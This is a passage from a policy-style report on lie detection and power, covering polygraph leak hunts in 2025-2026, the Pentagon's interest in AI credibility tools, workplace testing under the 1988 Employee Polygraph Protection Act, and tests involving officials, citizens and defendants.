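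Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the secrets that employees decided not to sell. Deterrence probably weakens whenever employees learn that a spy has passed the test. A reliable detector would deter people whether or not the agency exaggerated what it could do. It would deter whistleblowers equally, unless the law stopped agencies from asking about contacts with journalists and legislators.

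### The leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has used the polygraph widely to look for people who talk to the press. Defense One reported that in 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security began using it more often and more punitively to find internal critics. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. This was a loyalty test, since criticizing a director in private is not a leak or a crime. By May 2026 the tests were so closely associated with Patel that Techdirt titled an article *Kash Patel’s ‘Leadership’ Is Pretty Much Just Libel Lawsuits And Lie Detectors* (2026).

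In the summer of 2026, examiners gave polygraph tests to several dozen people, including senior military commanders responsible for whole regions of the world. President Trump was furious that journalists had reported classified details of US weapons stockpiles, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). Officials told CBS that polygraphs are often routine at this level, but that testing so many people at once was extremely rare. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reported that about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, were tested.

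Two of CBS News's sources said that nobody failed the questions about leaking, but this is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems. At its more sensitive setting, the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph would flag about eight of 50 honest officers, and the chance of flagging none would be about 1 in 6,000. If the real polygraph is no more accurate, the examiners must have used a much more lenient standard or explained away some suspicious results. At the council's lenient setting, a guilty officer would have an 80% chance of passing.

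The president may therefore have learned very little about who leaked, but every officer could see what might happen to anyone suspected of talking to a journalist. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) wrote that 27 years at the CIA had made him wary of the certainty such tests can seem to offer, and he described them in his headline as "more theater than fact". By November, the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with lie detector tests, according to McHardy (2026) in *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

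This kind of fear can leave leaders less well informed. Defense One warns that the tests may discourage officials from speaking frankly inside the government, and that harsh internal enforcement has tended to lower morale and reduce the flow of information. An official who is afraid to criticize a policy in an email will not warn the president that it is failing, so Wintrobe's dilemma can arise in a democracy too. A president with a reliable detector could escape part of the dilemma by asking officials what they really thought, but officials would be even less likely to put criticism in writing.

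Governments also choose which leaks to investigate. As Defense One points out, officials often tolerate leaks that support the government's story and pursue those that embarrass it. A more accurate lie detector would not correct this. If ten officials had spoken to reporters without permission and the president tested only the two who had embarrassed him, it would correctly identify both, but the other eight would keep their jobs.

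Testing could spread to people outside the government. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* points out that US law lets the government test employees of some military contractors, and argues that the law could also cover staff at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tests would probably begin as a search for foreign spies. The essay warns that, in the worst case, officials could use them to get rid of whistleblowers and employees who worry about safety.

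### The Pentagon's search for a better machine

The Pentagon has wanted to replace the polygraph for years. FAS's *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007) describes a directive that widened the Pentagon's polygraph programme to cover other existing and "potential" methods of judging truthfulness. The Intercept (2015) reported that by 2012 a contractor was developing a headset to measure an interviewee's pupils, skin moisture and heartbeat and give a verdict in real time. Another project, JEDI MIND, analysed one person's responses to judge whether their partner was trustworthy. None of these ideas had fully passed scientific tests.

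In October 2026 a dispute began over how much AI the Pentagon was adding. Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that as recently as July the department had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. She cited declassified slides and the department's earlier statements. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told her that such tools lacked scientific support and would compound existing errors. They also worried about civil liberties, because people who need a security clearance already have few rights to challenge a decision.

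The agency that vets people for clearances told Sternstein that its research on modernizing the polygraph did not include generative AI, large language models, voice analysis or the reading of facial expressions. It said it would keep watching those technologies in case they became useful. Its response did not mention another kind of AI in the slides, one that looks for patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

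That omission matters because officers at least know when they are taking a polygraph, and a secretary of state can threaten to resign over one. They would have no chance to refuse a program that secretly analysed the emails and recorded meetings of everyone with a clearance.

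## Employers and other firms that test workers and customers

Private employers also hold their staff's emails and recorded meetings, and most of their workers are easier to replace than a general. A firm usually has many applicants and each applicant has few offers, so the firm decides who takes a lie detector test. If it asks an applicant to take one, she can agree or look for work elsewhere. If she asks the chief executive to take one, the firm will probably hire someone else.

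At a 1987 hearing of the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, published that year as *Polygraphs in the Workplace*, Ernest DuBester of the AFL-CIO, a federation of US unions, pointed out that companies did little polygraph testing in their boardrooms. Yet a study for the Justice Department had estimated that securities fraud, kickbacks, embezzlement and insurance fraud cost business three times as much as pilfering by employees.

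### If a welder could test the shipyard

Suppose a shipyard wants to hire Grace, a welder. The yard would pay up to £40,000 a year and she would accept £32,000, but neither knows the other's limit. Without a reliable lie detector, they might settle on £36,000. If only the yard can test, it asks Grace for the lowest pay she would accept and offers her £32,000. If only Grace can test, she can hold out for £40,000. If both can, they know they have £8,000 to divide, and the larger share will probably go to whoever can wait longer. An equal right to ask questions need not lead to an equal split, because the yard can leave the job empty for a month more easily than Grace can go without a month's pay.

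Mutual testing would still prevent some damaging misunderstandings. Without it, Grace might falsely claim that she wants at least £41,000, and the yard might believe her and give up. A strike can also start when a union doesn't believe a director who says that a 6% pay rise would close the yard. A test would show whether he believed it, though not whether his calculations were correct.

Layoffs are harder for Grace to ask about. The yard asks whether she plans to leave within a year, and she knows the answer. When she asks the personnel manager whether the yard plans to cut jobs, he honestly says no, because head office hasn't told him it will close the yard in March. Unlike Grace, who has to answer for herself, a firm can choose a spokesman who doesn't know its secrets. She would have to question the people who make the decision, and they won't take a test for every new welder.

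Both sides have good reasons to ask about safety. The yard wants to know whether Grace has ever faked a weld inspection, and she wants to know whether managers have ignored warnings about fumes. But Grace loses her job if she gives a bad answer, while all she can do with a bad answer from the manager is decide whether to breathe the fumes. For her question to have as much effect, the law would have to let her refuse dangerous work on full pay, or require the manager's answer to go to a safety inspector.

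A union could correct part of this imbalance, because the yard can easily do without one welder who insists on a test but not without all 300 workers. The union's representative could question the chief executive once on their behalf and publish the answers.

### Two million polygraph tests a year

In the 1980s, American employers made wide use of the polygraph, which is much less reliable than the AI lie detectors this report considers. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), examiners were giving more than two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. About 70% of the tests were for job applicants, another 15% were random checks on existing staff, and only 15% concerned a specific incident, such as a theft. The American Polygraph Association disputed the total, since nobody kept a register of examiners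 or tests.

The tests appealed to employers partly because of their price. A test cost less than an extensive background search, the Congressional Research Service (1985) noted, and some took no more than 15 minutes.

Witnesses told the committee that examiners asked about union activities, political beliefs, sex, debts, drinking and family problems. Robert Abrams, New York's attorney general, added that examiners asked about arrests and medical histories, which employers could not legally ask about, and gave employers the answers. He described two women who had worked at a department store for 12½ and 23 years. The store picked them for a random test, fired both when they failed and refused to release the report. In another case, an examiner kept a 16-year-old girl attached to the machine for two and a half hours in the basement of the store where she worked, until she confessed to stealing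 money, although none was missing. A reliable detector could have cleared the two women, and would have flagged the girl's confession as a lie.

This kind of screening had very little scientific support. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review for Congress, found meaningful evidence of the polygraph's validity only in investigations of specific crimes. It found only four studies directly relevant to security screening of staff, and all had serious design flaws.

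Abrams calculated that the tests wrongly labeled at least 400,000 honest people as liars each year. He applied the review's finding that polygraphs wrongly flagged an average of 19% of truthful people in criminal investigations to nearly two million workplace tests. This is only a rough guess, since it treats almost everyone tested as honest and relies on the disputed total number of tests. The committee expected its bill to save 100,000 to 300,000 people from wrongly losing job opportunities.

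### What Congress banned, and for whom

Many states already restricted the tests, but employers found ways around the laws. Requiring a test was a crime in New Jersey, so some firms there sent their workers to New York to take one.

Congress responded with the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*. It forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, to ask about the results of earlier tests, or to punish anyone for refusing or failing one. Workers cannot sign these rights away in a contract. Employers who break the law can be fined up to $10,000 and sued by the people they tested.

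The Act makes exceptions for some private employers. Security firms can give polygraph tests to applicants who would guard places such as power plants or valuables such as cash, and drug companies can test applicants who would handle controlled drugs. Any employer can also ask an employee to take a polygraph test about a specific loss, under rules that cover all five points of control:

| Point of control | Rule when an employer investigates a loss |
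|---|---|
| Who may ask | An employer with reasonable suspicion of an employee who had access to the missing property |
| What they may ask | Relevant questions the employee has seen in writing, but nothing about religion, race, politics, sex or unions |
| Who must answer | Nobody, and the employee can stop the test at any time |
| Who runs the machine | An examiner with any licence the state requires, who gives at most five tests a day, each lasting at least 90 minutes |
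| What may follow | No punishment for a failed test or a refusal without additional evidence |

The last rule is weaker than it looks, because the "additional evidence" can be the same evidence that justified asking for the test. An employer with good reason to suspect a cashier can therefore ask her to take a test and fire her if she refuses.

Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, wrote that the Act eliminated 85% of tests. The committee estimated that the same share of tests were given to applicants or at random, so Cross's figure is probably a forecast rather than a count.

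Congress exempted federal, state and local governments from the Act. It also let the federal government test employees of many contractors for intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. The CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an internal memo, records that congressional staff were willing to address any concerns the agency's exemptions didn't cover. Congress allowed government screening while banning screening by almost all other employers, even though it had evidence that government screening was unproven. The Office of Technology Assessment had written its review to help Congress judge the government's plans for more polygraph testing.

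The Senate committee argued that the Constitution already protects government employees but not private ones. In 1987 the Texas Supreme Court had ruled that a state agency's polygraph tests violated its employees' privacy. The committee also found that most of the evidence of abuse came from private firms. These differences are real, but a government clerk has to win a constitutional argument to get the protection that the Act gives a shop assistant. Senator Dan Quayle, who opposed the bill as federal interference, called it a double standard to ban the polygraph as unreliable "except where screening is important".

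The Act would also apply to a reliable lie detector, because it covers any mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. The exceptions for private employers allow only the polygraph, so a drug company could keep testing applicants with an unreliable machine but could not switch to a reliable one, which would be hard to defend. Supporters of the ban argued mainly that the polygraph made errors, and employers would argue that a reliable detector had removed the reason for the ban. But the committee also objected that screening tests inherently invade privacy, and this objection would still apply.

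### Eyes, voices and video interviews

Employers in other countries have been able to buy newer machines. Converus, a Utah company, sells EyeDetect, the 30-minute eye test. Oravec quotes a 2019 list of customers that includes FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico, which used the test to screen out drivers with criminal histories. The credit agency Experian tested its staff in Colombia to check whether they were manipulating its database to get loans for relatives. According to WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*, Converus said that individual branches of McDonald's, Best Western and other chains had used the test in Guatemala and Panama. The US State Department, which the 1988 Act does not cover, paid $25,000 to use it on local applicants for jobs at its embassy in Guatemala.

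Converus cites studies in which EyeDetect was correct about 85% of the time, with samples of up to 150 people. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, said he would be reluctant to use it outside the laboratory until other researchers had repeated the results, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

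Huckauf (2026), in *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, asked people to choose a card and then reveal it, conceal it or pretend they had chosen another. Their pupils widened when they saw their chosen card, even when they were concealing it. But when they lied in answer to spoken questions, their eye movements changed little, and the best sign of a lie was a slower answer. Eye tracking may therefore be better at showing that a worker recognizes a stolen necklace than at showing that she is lying about her past, which is what most employers want to know.

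Voice analysis needs only a telephone call, which makes it easy to use on customers. Nemesysco, an Israeli company, told MIT Technology Review that debt collectors used its software to measure debtors' emotions. British insurers have used voice analysis on people making claims, and the British government began trying it on benefit claimants in 2007. The government ended the trials in 2010 because they had not shown convincingly that the method worked or saved money. Such trials are hard to interpret because some people who drop their claims when they hear about the test may have been lying, while others may have been honest but frightened.

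Online firms can judge customers without asking them extra questions. Neuro-ID, a company in Montana, gave loan applicants a score from 1 to 100 based on how they typed and moved the mouse. An applicant who hesitated over her household income could lose points, even if she was only trying to remember what her husband earned. In the company's own study of 20,000 applications to an online shop, fewer than half of the lowest-scoring applicants turned out to be fraudulent. The 1988 Act protects workers and job applicants, so it would not help these customers.

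Software that assesses video interviews can be hard to classify as either a lie detector or an ordinary hiring tool. In Massachusetts, which bans lie detectors in hiring, a job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews that he said used AI to judge applicants' integrity. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2024, but the two sides settled before any court decided whether the software was a lie detector. The senators who worked on the 1988 Act wanted its definition of a lie detector to include devices that companies might sell for that purpose in future. A company might try to avoid the definition by calling its product a test of "conscientiousness", though in the EU separate rules restrict software that infers workers' emotions.

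### What firms could gain

Firms have a strong case for wanting a lie detector that works. William Zierden of the electronics chain Circuit City, who spoke for the US Chamber of Commerce at the 1987 hearing, said that crime cost American businesses at least $40 billion a year. He cited an estimate that employee theft raised prices by 10–15%. Earlier in the hearing, DuBester had cited the Justice Department study to argue that such figures had little reliable data behind them. The committee also found no evidence that businesses lost more in states that banned polygraph tests. This suggests that the polygraph did little to prevent theft, but a reliable detector might do much better.

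It might also help honest people who have trouble proving their honesty. William Scheve, president of the American Polygraph Association, argued that without the polygraph, jobs would go to people with local connections and work histories that employers could easily check, which could hurt black and Hispanic applicants. But Abrams had received complaints about an examiner who failed a much higher percentage of black people than white people. Scheve's argument would be much stronger for a machine that was equally accurate for everyone. A refugee whose former employer no longer exists could show that she had never stolen from it.

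Friedman argues more broadly that a lie detector would reduce the costs of both buying goods and making them in-house. A firm makes things itself when that is cheaper than buying them. Buying is expensive partly because suppliers may lie about their products, and in-house production is expensive partly because workers and bosses tell each other what they want the other to believe.

Suppose a bicycle maker needs brakes that cost £10 to produce. If it makes them itself, misleading reports from its workshop add £3. If it buys them, checking the supplier's promises adds £4, so it makes its own for £13. If a lie detector cuts the cost of misleading reports to £2 and the cost of checking the supplier to £1, the firm will buy its brakes for £11 and close its workshop. If the detector instead cuts the cost of misleading reports to £1 and the cost of checking to £3, the firm will keep making brakes,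 also for £11. Friedman therefore concludes that firms might grow or shrink, but society should become richer either way.

His argument assumes that the detector is cheap and available to almost everyone. That is plausible for the bicycle maker and its supplier, which can test each other before they sign a contract, but less plausible inside the firm. The managing director can ask the head of the workshop whether the brakes will be ready by June, but the head of the workshop may not dare to ask whether the director plans to close the workshop. If workers expect to lose their jobs for answering honestly, they may avoid learning about problems that their bosses could ask about, and the firm would lose information it used to get.

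### Tests for union sympathy

An employer could also use a lie detector to keep a union out. Suppose 55 of a warehouse's 100 workers would vote for a union, and 20 workers leave each year, including 11 supporters. If the employer asks every applicant about unions and hires only opponents, support falls to 44 within a year and the union loses the vote. The employer has not fired anyone, and rejected applicants may never learn why they didn't get the job.

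Workers often keep quiet about a union until they know that many others support it, for the same reason that people hide their opinions in a dictatorship. An employer with a lie detector could identify the supporters before they knew about each other. It could find many of them without mentioning unions, by asking workers "Do you trust your manager?" The language-based method that seemed to reveal hidden liking and dislike would suit this purpose better, so the employer might not even need a lie detector.

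The 1988 Act protects most private-sector workers in the US from such tests through its general ban and list of forbidden questions. But it does not protect teachers, police officers or other public employees, many of whom belong to unions. Elsewhere, a law against discrimination may be hard to enforce unless a labour inspector can use a lie detector when asking managers why they rejected an applicant.

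### The company that keeps the results

The company that sells the tests has a separate kind of power, because it may see the results from every client, while each employer sees only those of its own applicants. The president of Converus told MIT Technology Review that the company had trained its algorithm on hundreds of thousands of interviews. Silent Talker, a British program that looks for facial signs of lying, sent data from its clients' videos to a server for analysis.

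A vendor could combine such records into a rating that follows people from job to job. Oravec describes research on "integrity scores", which would build up a profile of how likely someone is to lie. Something similar happened with the polygraph, even without computers. The department store that fired the two women shared information about employees with other stores, and both women struggled to find new work.

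Shared records make a false positive much more harmful. Suppose 50,000 honest people in a city look for work, and every employer uses a detector that flags one honest person in 1,000. If each employer runs its own test and the errors are independent, an honest person who fails one test will almost certainly pass the next. If the vendor instead gives every employer the result of the first test, about 50 honest people cannot get a job anywhere in the city.

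The vendor could also analyse old recordings for new purposes. If a woman answered questions about theft at 20, a newer program could use the same recording when she was 30 to judge her attitude to authority. She would have no chance to refuse the second test and might never learn about it.

Vendors that charge for each test also earn more when more people fail. DuBester made this complaint about polygraph examiners in 1987. An employer with 100 jobs to fill needs about 111 tests if 90% of applicants pass, but 200 if only half do. A vendor that served a whole industry could increase its income with one small change to the threshold for failing, and employers might conclude that applicants had become less honest.

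Under the 1988 Act, a polygraph examiner may give results only to the examinee, anyone the examinee names in writing, the employer who requested the test, or a body with a court order. Examiners must keep their records for at least three years, but the Act sets no deadline for destroying them. Destroying records early would keep old recordings from being used against people, but it would also remove the evidence someone needs to challenge a false result. One solution would be for the vendor to delete its copy as soon as it reports the result, while an independent archive keeps another that only the examinee can release.

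## Citizens who test officials, test each other or prove their own honesty

An examinee who had a copy of her test that only she could release could use her answers in her own defence. People with little power could also benefit from lie detectors by testing the officials who govern them or checking whether a stranger deserves their trust. But the same detectors would let neighbours and spouses interrogate each other.

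### Random tests for officials

The Humanist suggests using accurate lie detectors only for random tests of government officials, high and low, about illegal influences on their work. Anyone who objected could choose another career. Bribes may total a trillion dollars a year, by one estimate it mentions, but more harm may come from honest businesses staying away from corrupt countries.

Suppose a country has 20,000 officials, 5% of whom take bribes, and an inspectorate tests 2,000 of them at random each year. A reliable machine would flag about 100 bribe-takers and two honest officials. An official who took bribes for ten years would have a 65% chance of being tested at least once. If only one official in 1,000 took bribes, the programme would flag two guilty people and two innocent ones a year, so it is best suited to places where corruption is common.

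Asking only about bribery would also stop the programme from becoming a loyalty test. The clerk who gave the contract to a newspaper would pass, because nobody had paid him to do it.

The inspectorate could find illegal orders by questioning the people who receive them. If a minister gives such an order to five officials and each has a 10% chance of being tested that year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will have to reveal it. Plans to hold on to power are harder to find. A candidate who promises to leave office if she loses may mean it but change her mind four years later, so the inspectorate would have to keep asking during her term whether she had discussed ways to stay.

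David Brin gave the best-known argument for watching the powerful in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities where cameras on every lamp post have almost ended street crime. In one, the cameras report only to the police. In the other, anyone can watch any street camera, as well as the police station and the room where officers monitor the cameras. Brin thinks cameras will spread regardless of the law, and that the real choice is who gets to use them.

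Brin (2015), in *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement*, mentioned "genuine lie detectors" as another technology that could force this choice. He argued that a law against snooping by the powerful works only if the powerful are already accountable enough to obey it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *Privacy and Power* (2008) that sharing information equally does not help people who have less power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases and put the driver on a watch list, but the driver can do nothing comparable with the officer's name. One reader answered that in Brin's society the driver could look up every search the officer had made and report any abuse. That would help only if someone with power over the officer acted on the report.

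Schneier and Brin disagree less about officials. Like Brin, Schneier wants cameras on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He reasons that openness in government narrows the gap in power between the government and the public, while forcing ordinary people to be open widens it.

Citizens would find it harder to test officials with lie detectors than to film them, because a police chief can refuse to answer questions. Testing officials would therefore require a law that makes them answer, and legislators would have to pass it knowing that it could catch some of them lying. Brin observed that when privacy and accountability conflict, people want privacy for themselves and accountability for everyone else.

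### Officials who choose their own test

Politicians have already begun to use the polygraph to advertise their honesty. In 2026 Mauricio Kuri, the governor of Querétaro in Mexico, asked political parties to have their candidates tested, to keep out people with links to organized crime. GlobalMedia's *Mauricio Kuri abre la posibilidad de someterse a prueba de polígrafo* (2026) reported that politicians from other parties dared him to take the test himself. In September he published a video in which he answered seven yes-or-no questions and an examiner declared him "not suspicious". He then challenged candidates from every party to do the same, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Gobernador de Querétaro se somete a polígrafo y reta a aspirantes* (2026).

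The dare worked, which suggests that public pressure can get a powerful person to take a test. But Kuri said he had asked for the testing company to be hired (Mascott, *Presenta Kuri examen de confianza con empresa Sapiens*, 2026). His rival Santiago Nieto dismissed the result the next day, saying that the test is 70% effective and that a "professional liar" like any member of Kuri's party could beat it (GlobalMedia, *Santiago Nieto desacredita prueba de polígrafo de Mauricio Kuri*, 2026).

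If the test misses 30% of liars and its errors are independent, a dishonest politician who secretly took it at four companies would have a 76% chance of passing at least once. He could then publish that result and hide the others. Nothing suggests that Kuri did this, but voters can't rule it out when a politician arranges his own test. They could trust the result more if his opponents wrote the questions, an independent body chose the operator, and he had to announce the test before taking it.

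In March 2026, President Michael Randrianirina of Madagascar, a colonel who had seized power in a coup five months earlier, ordered polygraph tests for would-be ministers but did not take one himself. He wanted people who were "more than 60% clean", and only those who passed would get an interview with him and the prime minister, according to Associated Press' *Madagascar's president orders lie detector tests for candidates* (2026). A member of the youth movement whose protests had helped bring down the previous president called the tests "a joke and embarrassing", Graphic Online's *Madagascar’s military ruler decrees that ministers must pass lie detector tests* reported.

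A polygraph cannot measure how corrupt someone is, so Randrianirina had to decide which admissions to overlook. He could have forgiven a friend's bribes and rejected a critic for smaller ones. There is no evidence that he did, but the public could not check. A reliable machine would not solve this problem and might make things worse, because a president who knew exactly what each minister had done could threaten to reveal it.

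Officials may also refuse tests on the grounds that they have secrets to protect, and some of these secrets are legitimate. A foreign minister asked whether she was negotiating with a rebel group could ruin the talks by answering or refusing to answer. But asking whether a contractor paid for her holiday would rarely expose a state secret. A law could set the questions in advance, and judges with security clearances could hear any answer that involved secret work.

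Even a test that the official did not control might have little effect on his supporters. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed Americans corrections of false claims that Donald Trump had made about crime and unemployment. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not change how people felt about him. A lie detector would add evidence that a politician had lied deliberately, which might matter more to voters. Still, giving a failed test about bribery to a prosecutor, who could get the politician's bank records, would probably do more good than only broadcasting it on television.

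### Politicians who believe themselves

Friedman points out that a talent for believing what suits you could be especially useful to politicians who faced a lie detector. Suppose three candidates are running for mayor. Alma says the city can't cut taxes without closing libraries. Boris knows she is right but promises to cut taxes and keep every library open. Carl makes the same promise and believes it.

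Without a lie detector, Boris and Carl compete for voters who like the promise. A test would expose Boris, and many of his voters would move to Carl. That could be a worse outcome, because Boris might have quietly dropped the promise after the election, while Carl would try to keep it. If Carl weren't running, the test would help Alma. So whether lie detectors improved politics would depend partly on how common candidates like Carl are.

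Testing officials might lead more of them to believe their own false claims. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, gave people a difficult reasoning task and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more overconfident about their results, even in private. In another part of the research, raising people's confidence made them more persuasive. Politicians gain much more than these participants did from being persuasive, and if they faced a lie detector, they could safely make a false claim only if they believed it.

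People deceive themselves more easily about motives and predictions than about recent events. An official may convince himself that a contractor paid for his holiday in Spain out of friendship, but he is unlikely to forget that the contractor paid. Officials can also give sincere but wrong answers to questions about legality. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning, was not torture. An official who relied on their advice could have sincerely denied authorizing torture, but he would have found it much harder to deny authorizing anyone to pour water over a prisoner's face.

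### Friends, spouses and neighbours

Private citizens who test each other could build trust without knowing each other for years. *Transformative trustbuilding*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that if lie detectors were widely available, small groups could reach unprecedented levels of trust and cooperation. Members could identify people who join a group to exploit it, and honest people would have an advantage over manipulators. The essay acknowledges that lie detection could centralize power, but suggests that open access would decentralize it.

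Lending shows how large the gains could be. Suppose one in ten strangers who ask for a £1,000 loan intends to keep the money. To break even, a lender has to charge each of the other nine about £111. If everyone had to pass a reliable test of whether they meant to repay, the lender would need to charge each honest borrower only about 11p to cover the few cheats who got through. Some sincere borrowers would still lose their jobs and fail to pay. But many honest people who have no credit history, or no friends with money, could borrow much more cheaply.

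Critics of the essay replied that people would interrogate their partners constantly and leave anyone who refused. They also argued that minor secrets that now cause no trouble would destroy relationships. One critic wanted lie detection banned even for people who consent, and thought a ban would become more necessary as the technology improved. Defenders answered that groups could agree not to ask about some subjects. Another reader wondered why anyone would need a machine to trust a friend. Part of the answer is that people may also need to decide whether to trust a friend's friend, whom they may not know.

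The Economist has warned that lie detectors would bring "disaster", because small lies make family life possible. *The Future Of Lies*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, calls this an exaggeration, since humans evolved to live somewhere between complete openness and complete secrecy. People can also choose not to use a lie detector, so a wife who wants a compliment on her dress does not have to test her husband.

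People who want to control someone will use lie detectors on them, though. In 2014 the US broadcaster NPR surveyed more than 70 shelters for victims of domestic abuse, and 85% of them were helping people whose abusers had tracked them by GPS. This shows that abusers readily adopt this kind of technology, but not how many victims were tracked. An abusive man with a lie detector could ask his wife every evening whether she was planning to leave. If they both had one, she would find it harder to escape and would gain almost nothing from questioning him, because she already knows that he hits her.

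Communities could put similar pressure on their members. Brin (2016), in *Transparency battle is far from over*, wrote that the hardest problem for his own argument was whether a society that got rid of Big Brother would be oppressed by a majority of "little brothers", such as gossips and busybodies who enforce conformity. One reader of Schneier's essay gave the example of a gay person or an atheist living among Southern Baptists. If everyone there had to reveal their beliefs and relationships, that person would be in danger and most of the neighbours would lose nothing.

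False positives would add to the harm. If a town tested 1,000 residents on 20 kinds of serious misconduct, even a reliable machine would produce about 20 false accusations. The residents might have no inspectorate, no rival machine and no rule that a flag should only start an investigation.

But lie detectors could stop some witch hunts. In 1692 a court in Salem, Massachusetts, hanged 19 people who denied being witches, and executed nobody who stood by a confession. A lie detector would have shown that the denials were sincere and that many of the confessions were lies. It could also have exposed any accusers who were lying, but not those who believed their own stories. And a court that believed in witches might have decided that the Devil could fool a machine.

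Lie detectors seem most useful between strangers who are about to make a deal and can walk away, and most dangerous between people who can't easily leave each other. A law could allow tests for loans and business partnerships but forbid them within households. This law would be almost impossible to enforce if every phone had a lie detector. It would be easier to enforce if the machines worked only at licensed centres, where staff could ask each person in private whether someone had forced them to come.

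### Defendants who want to be tested

Some people would have good reason to demand a test. In 1992 Edward Scheffer, an American airman who worked as an informant in drug investigations, gave the Air Force a urine sample. Before the result came back, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test and saw no sign of deception when he denied using drugs since enlisting. The sample then tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken it and asked to present the polygraph result, but a military rule excluded all polygraph evidence. The court convicted him.

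The Supreme Court upheld the ban on polygraph evidence by eight votes to one in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). All eight justices in the majority relied on the lack of agreement that the polygraph was reliable. Four of them added that deciding whether witnesses are honest is the jury's job, but the other four did not accept that as a reason for the ban. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in his dissent that the Defense Department had given more than 400,000 polygraph tests between 1981 and 1997. The government was therefore willing to rely on polygraph tests but did not let Scheffer do so.

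The majority's concern about accuracy was reasonable. *Transformative trustbuilding* reproduces a 2012 paper by Daniel Langleben and Jane Moriarty, who cite a review commissioned by the Defense Department. The review estimated that the polygraph catches 59% of liars and clears 92% of honest people. Suppose 100 defendants say they are innocent and 90 of them are lying. At those rates, about 37 liars and nine honest defendants would pass, so only 20% of those who passed would be honest. With a reliable detector, the figure would be about 99%.

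So a reliable detector would remove the one reason that all eight justices accepted. But a court would still have to know how many tests a defendant had taken. A guilty person who secretly took 100 tests with independent errors would have almost a 10% chance of passing at least one, even with a reliable detector. Courts could require defendants to register each test before taking it.

The history of DNA testing suggests that people would not gain a right to take a lie detection test just because it was accurate. William Osborne, whom an Alaska jury had convicted of kidnapping and sexual assault, wanted to pay for a DNA test much more precise than the one used at his trial. The state still had the evidence but refused him access. In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had no constitutional right to the test, although it recognized that DNA testing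 could clear innocent people in a way no earlier method could. The majority wanted legislatures to set the rules. By then 46 states had passed laws on access to DNA evidence, but the last, Oklahoma, did so only in 2013, so some innocent prisoners had to wait years longer than others for access.

Osborne had also confessed to a parole board. Such boards often favour prisoners who admit guilt, so innocent prisoners have a reason to confess too. A lie detector could help to identify those false confessions. But a guilty man who has spent 20 years telling himself he is innocent might come to believe it, and could then pass the test. A pass would be a strong reason to reopen a case and look for other evidence, but it would be weaker proof than a DNA test, which does not depend on what the prisoner believes.

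An asylum seeker often has even less evidence than a prisoner. She may have fled without documents, and the police who beat her may have kept no record. A lie detector could support her account, though an official would still have to decide whether she would be in danger if she returned. The official might also ask whether she hoped to find better-paid work. Many people who flee persecution do, and a truthful yes could wrongly count against her. The test would protect her better if she chose the events it covered and the official could ask only about those.

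A whistleblower faces a similar risk. Suppose an accountant in the ministry heard the minister tell a colleague to give the contract to her brother. If he passes a test on what he heard, the minister can no longer dismiss him as a liar, and she will look bad if she refuses to be tested. But if the ministry runs the test, it can also ask which of his colleagues helped him. He needs access to an independent tester that asks only about the minister's conduct and keeps his name secret.

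All of these people would be safer if they alone could start a test and nobody learned when they chose not to. Otherwise, a right to prove one's innocence would soon become a duty, because anyone who declined would seem to have something to hide, as happens with job applicants.

### Who keeps the recording

The value of a test also depends on who keeps the record, because police who hold the only recording might never let anyone else hear it. Schneier describes the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested in 2005 over a shooting in New York. The detective testified that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Crespo was guilty, and a security camera had filmed the shooting. But after his lawyers produced the audio, prosecutors offered him seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury.

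Police body cameras were supposed to give the public this kind of protection. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports an experiment in which 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, were randomly assigned to wear a camera or not. The two groups used force and received complaints at about the same rate. This is strong evidence that the cameras had little effect on the officers who wore them, though officers without cameras may have behaved better because they often worked alongside colleagues who had them. The police department kept the recordings, so the experiment can't show whether cameras would have more effect if civilians controlled the recordings.

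Under a 2016 North Carolina law, police body camera recordings are not public records. The police can let people who appear in a recording watch it, but anyone who wants a copy needs a court order. Supporters say such rules protect the privacy of people filmed at terrible moments and keep publicity from influencing trials. Civil liberties groups objected that the law left the police in control of evidence about their own conduct.

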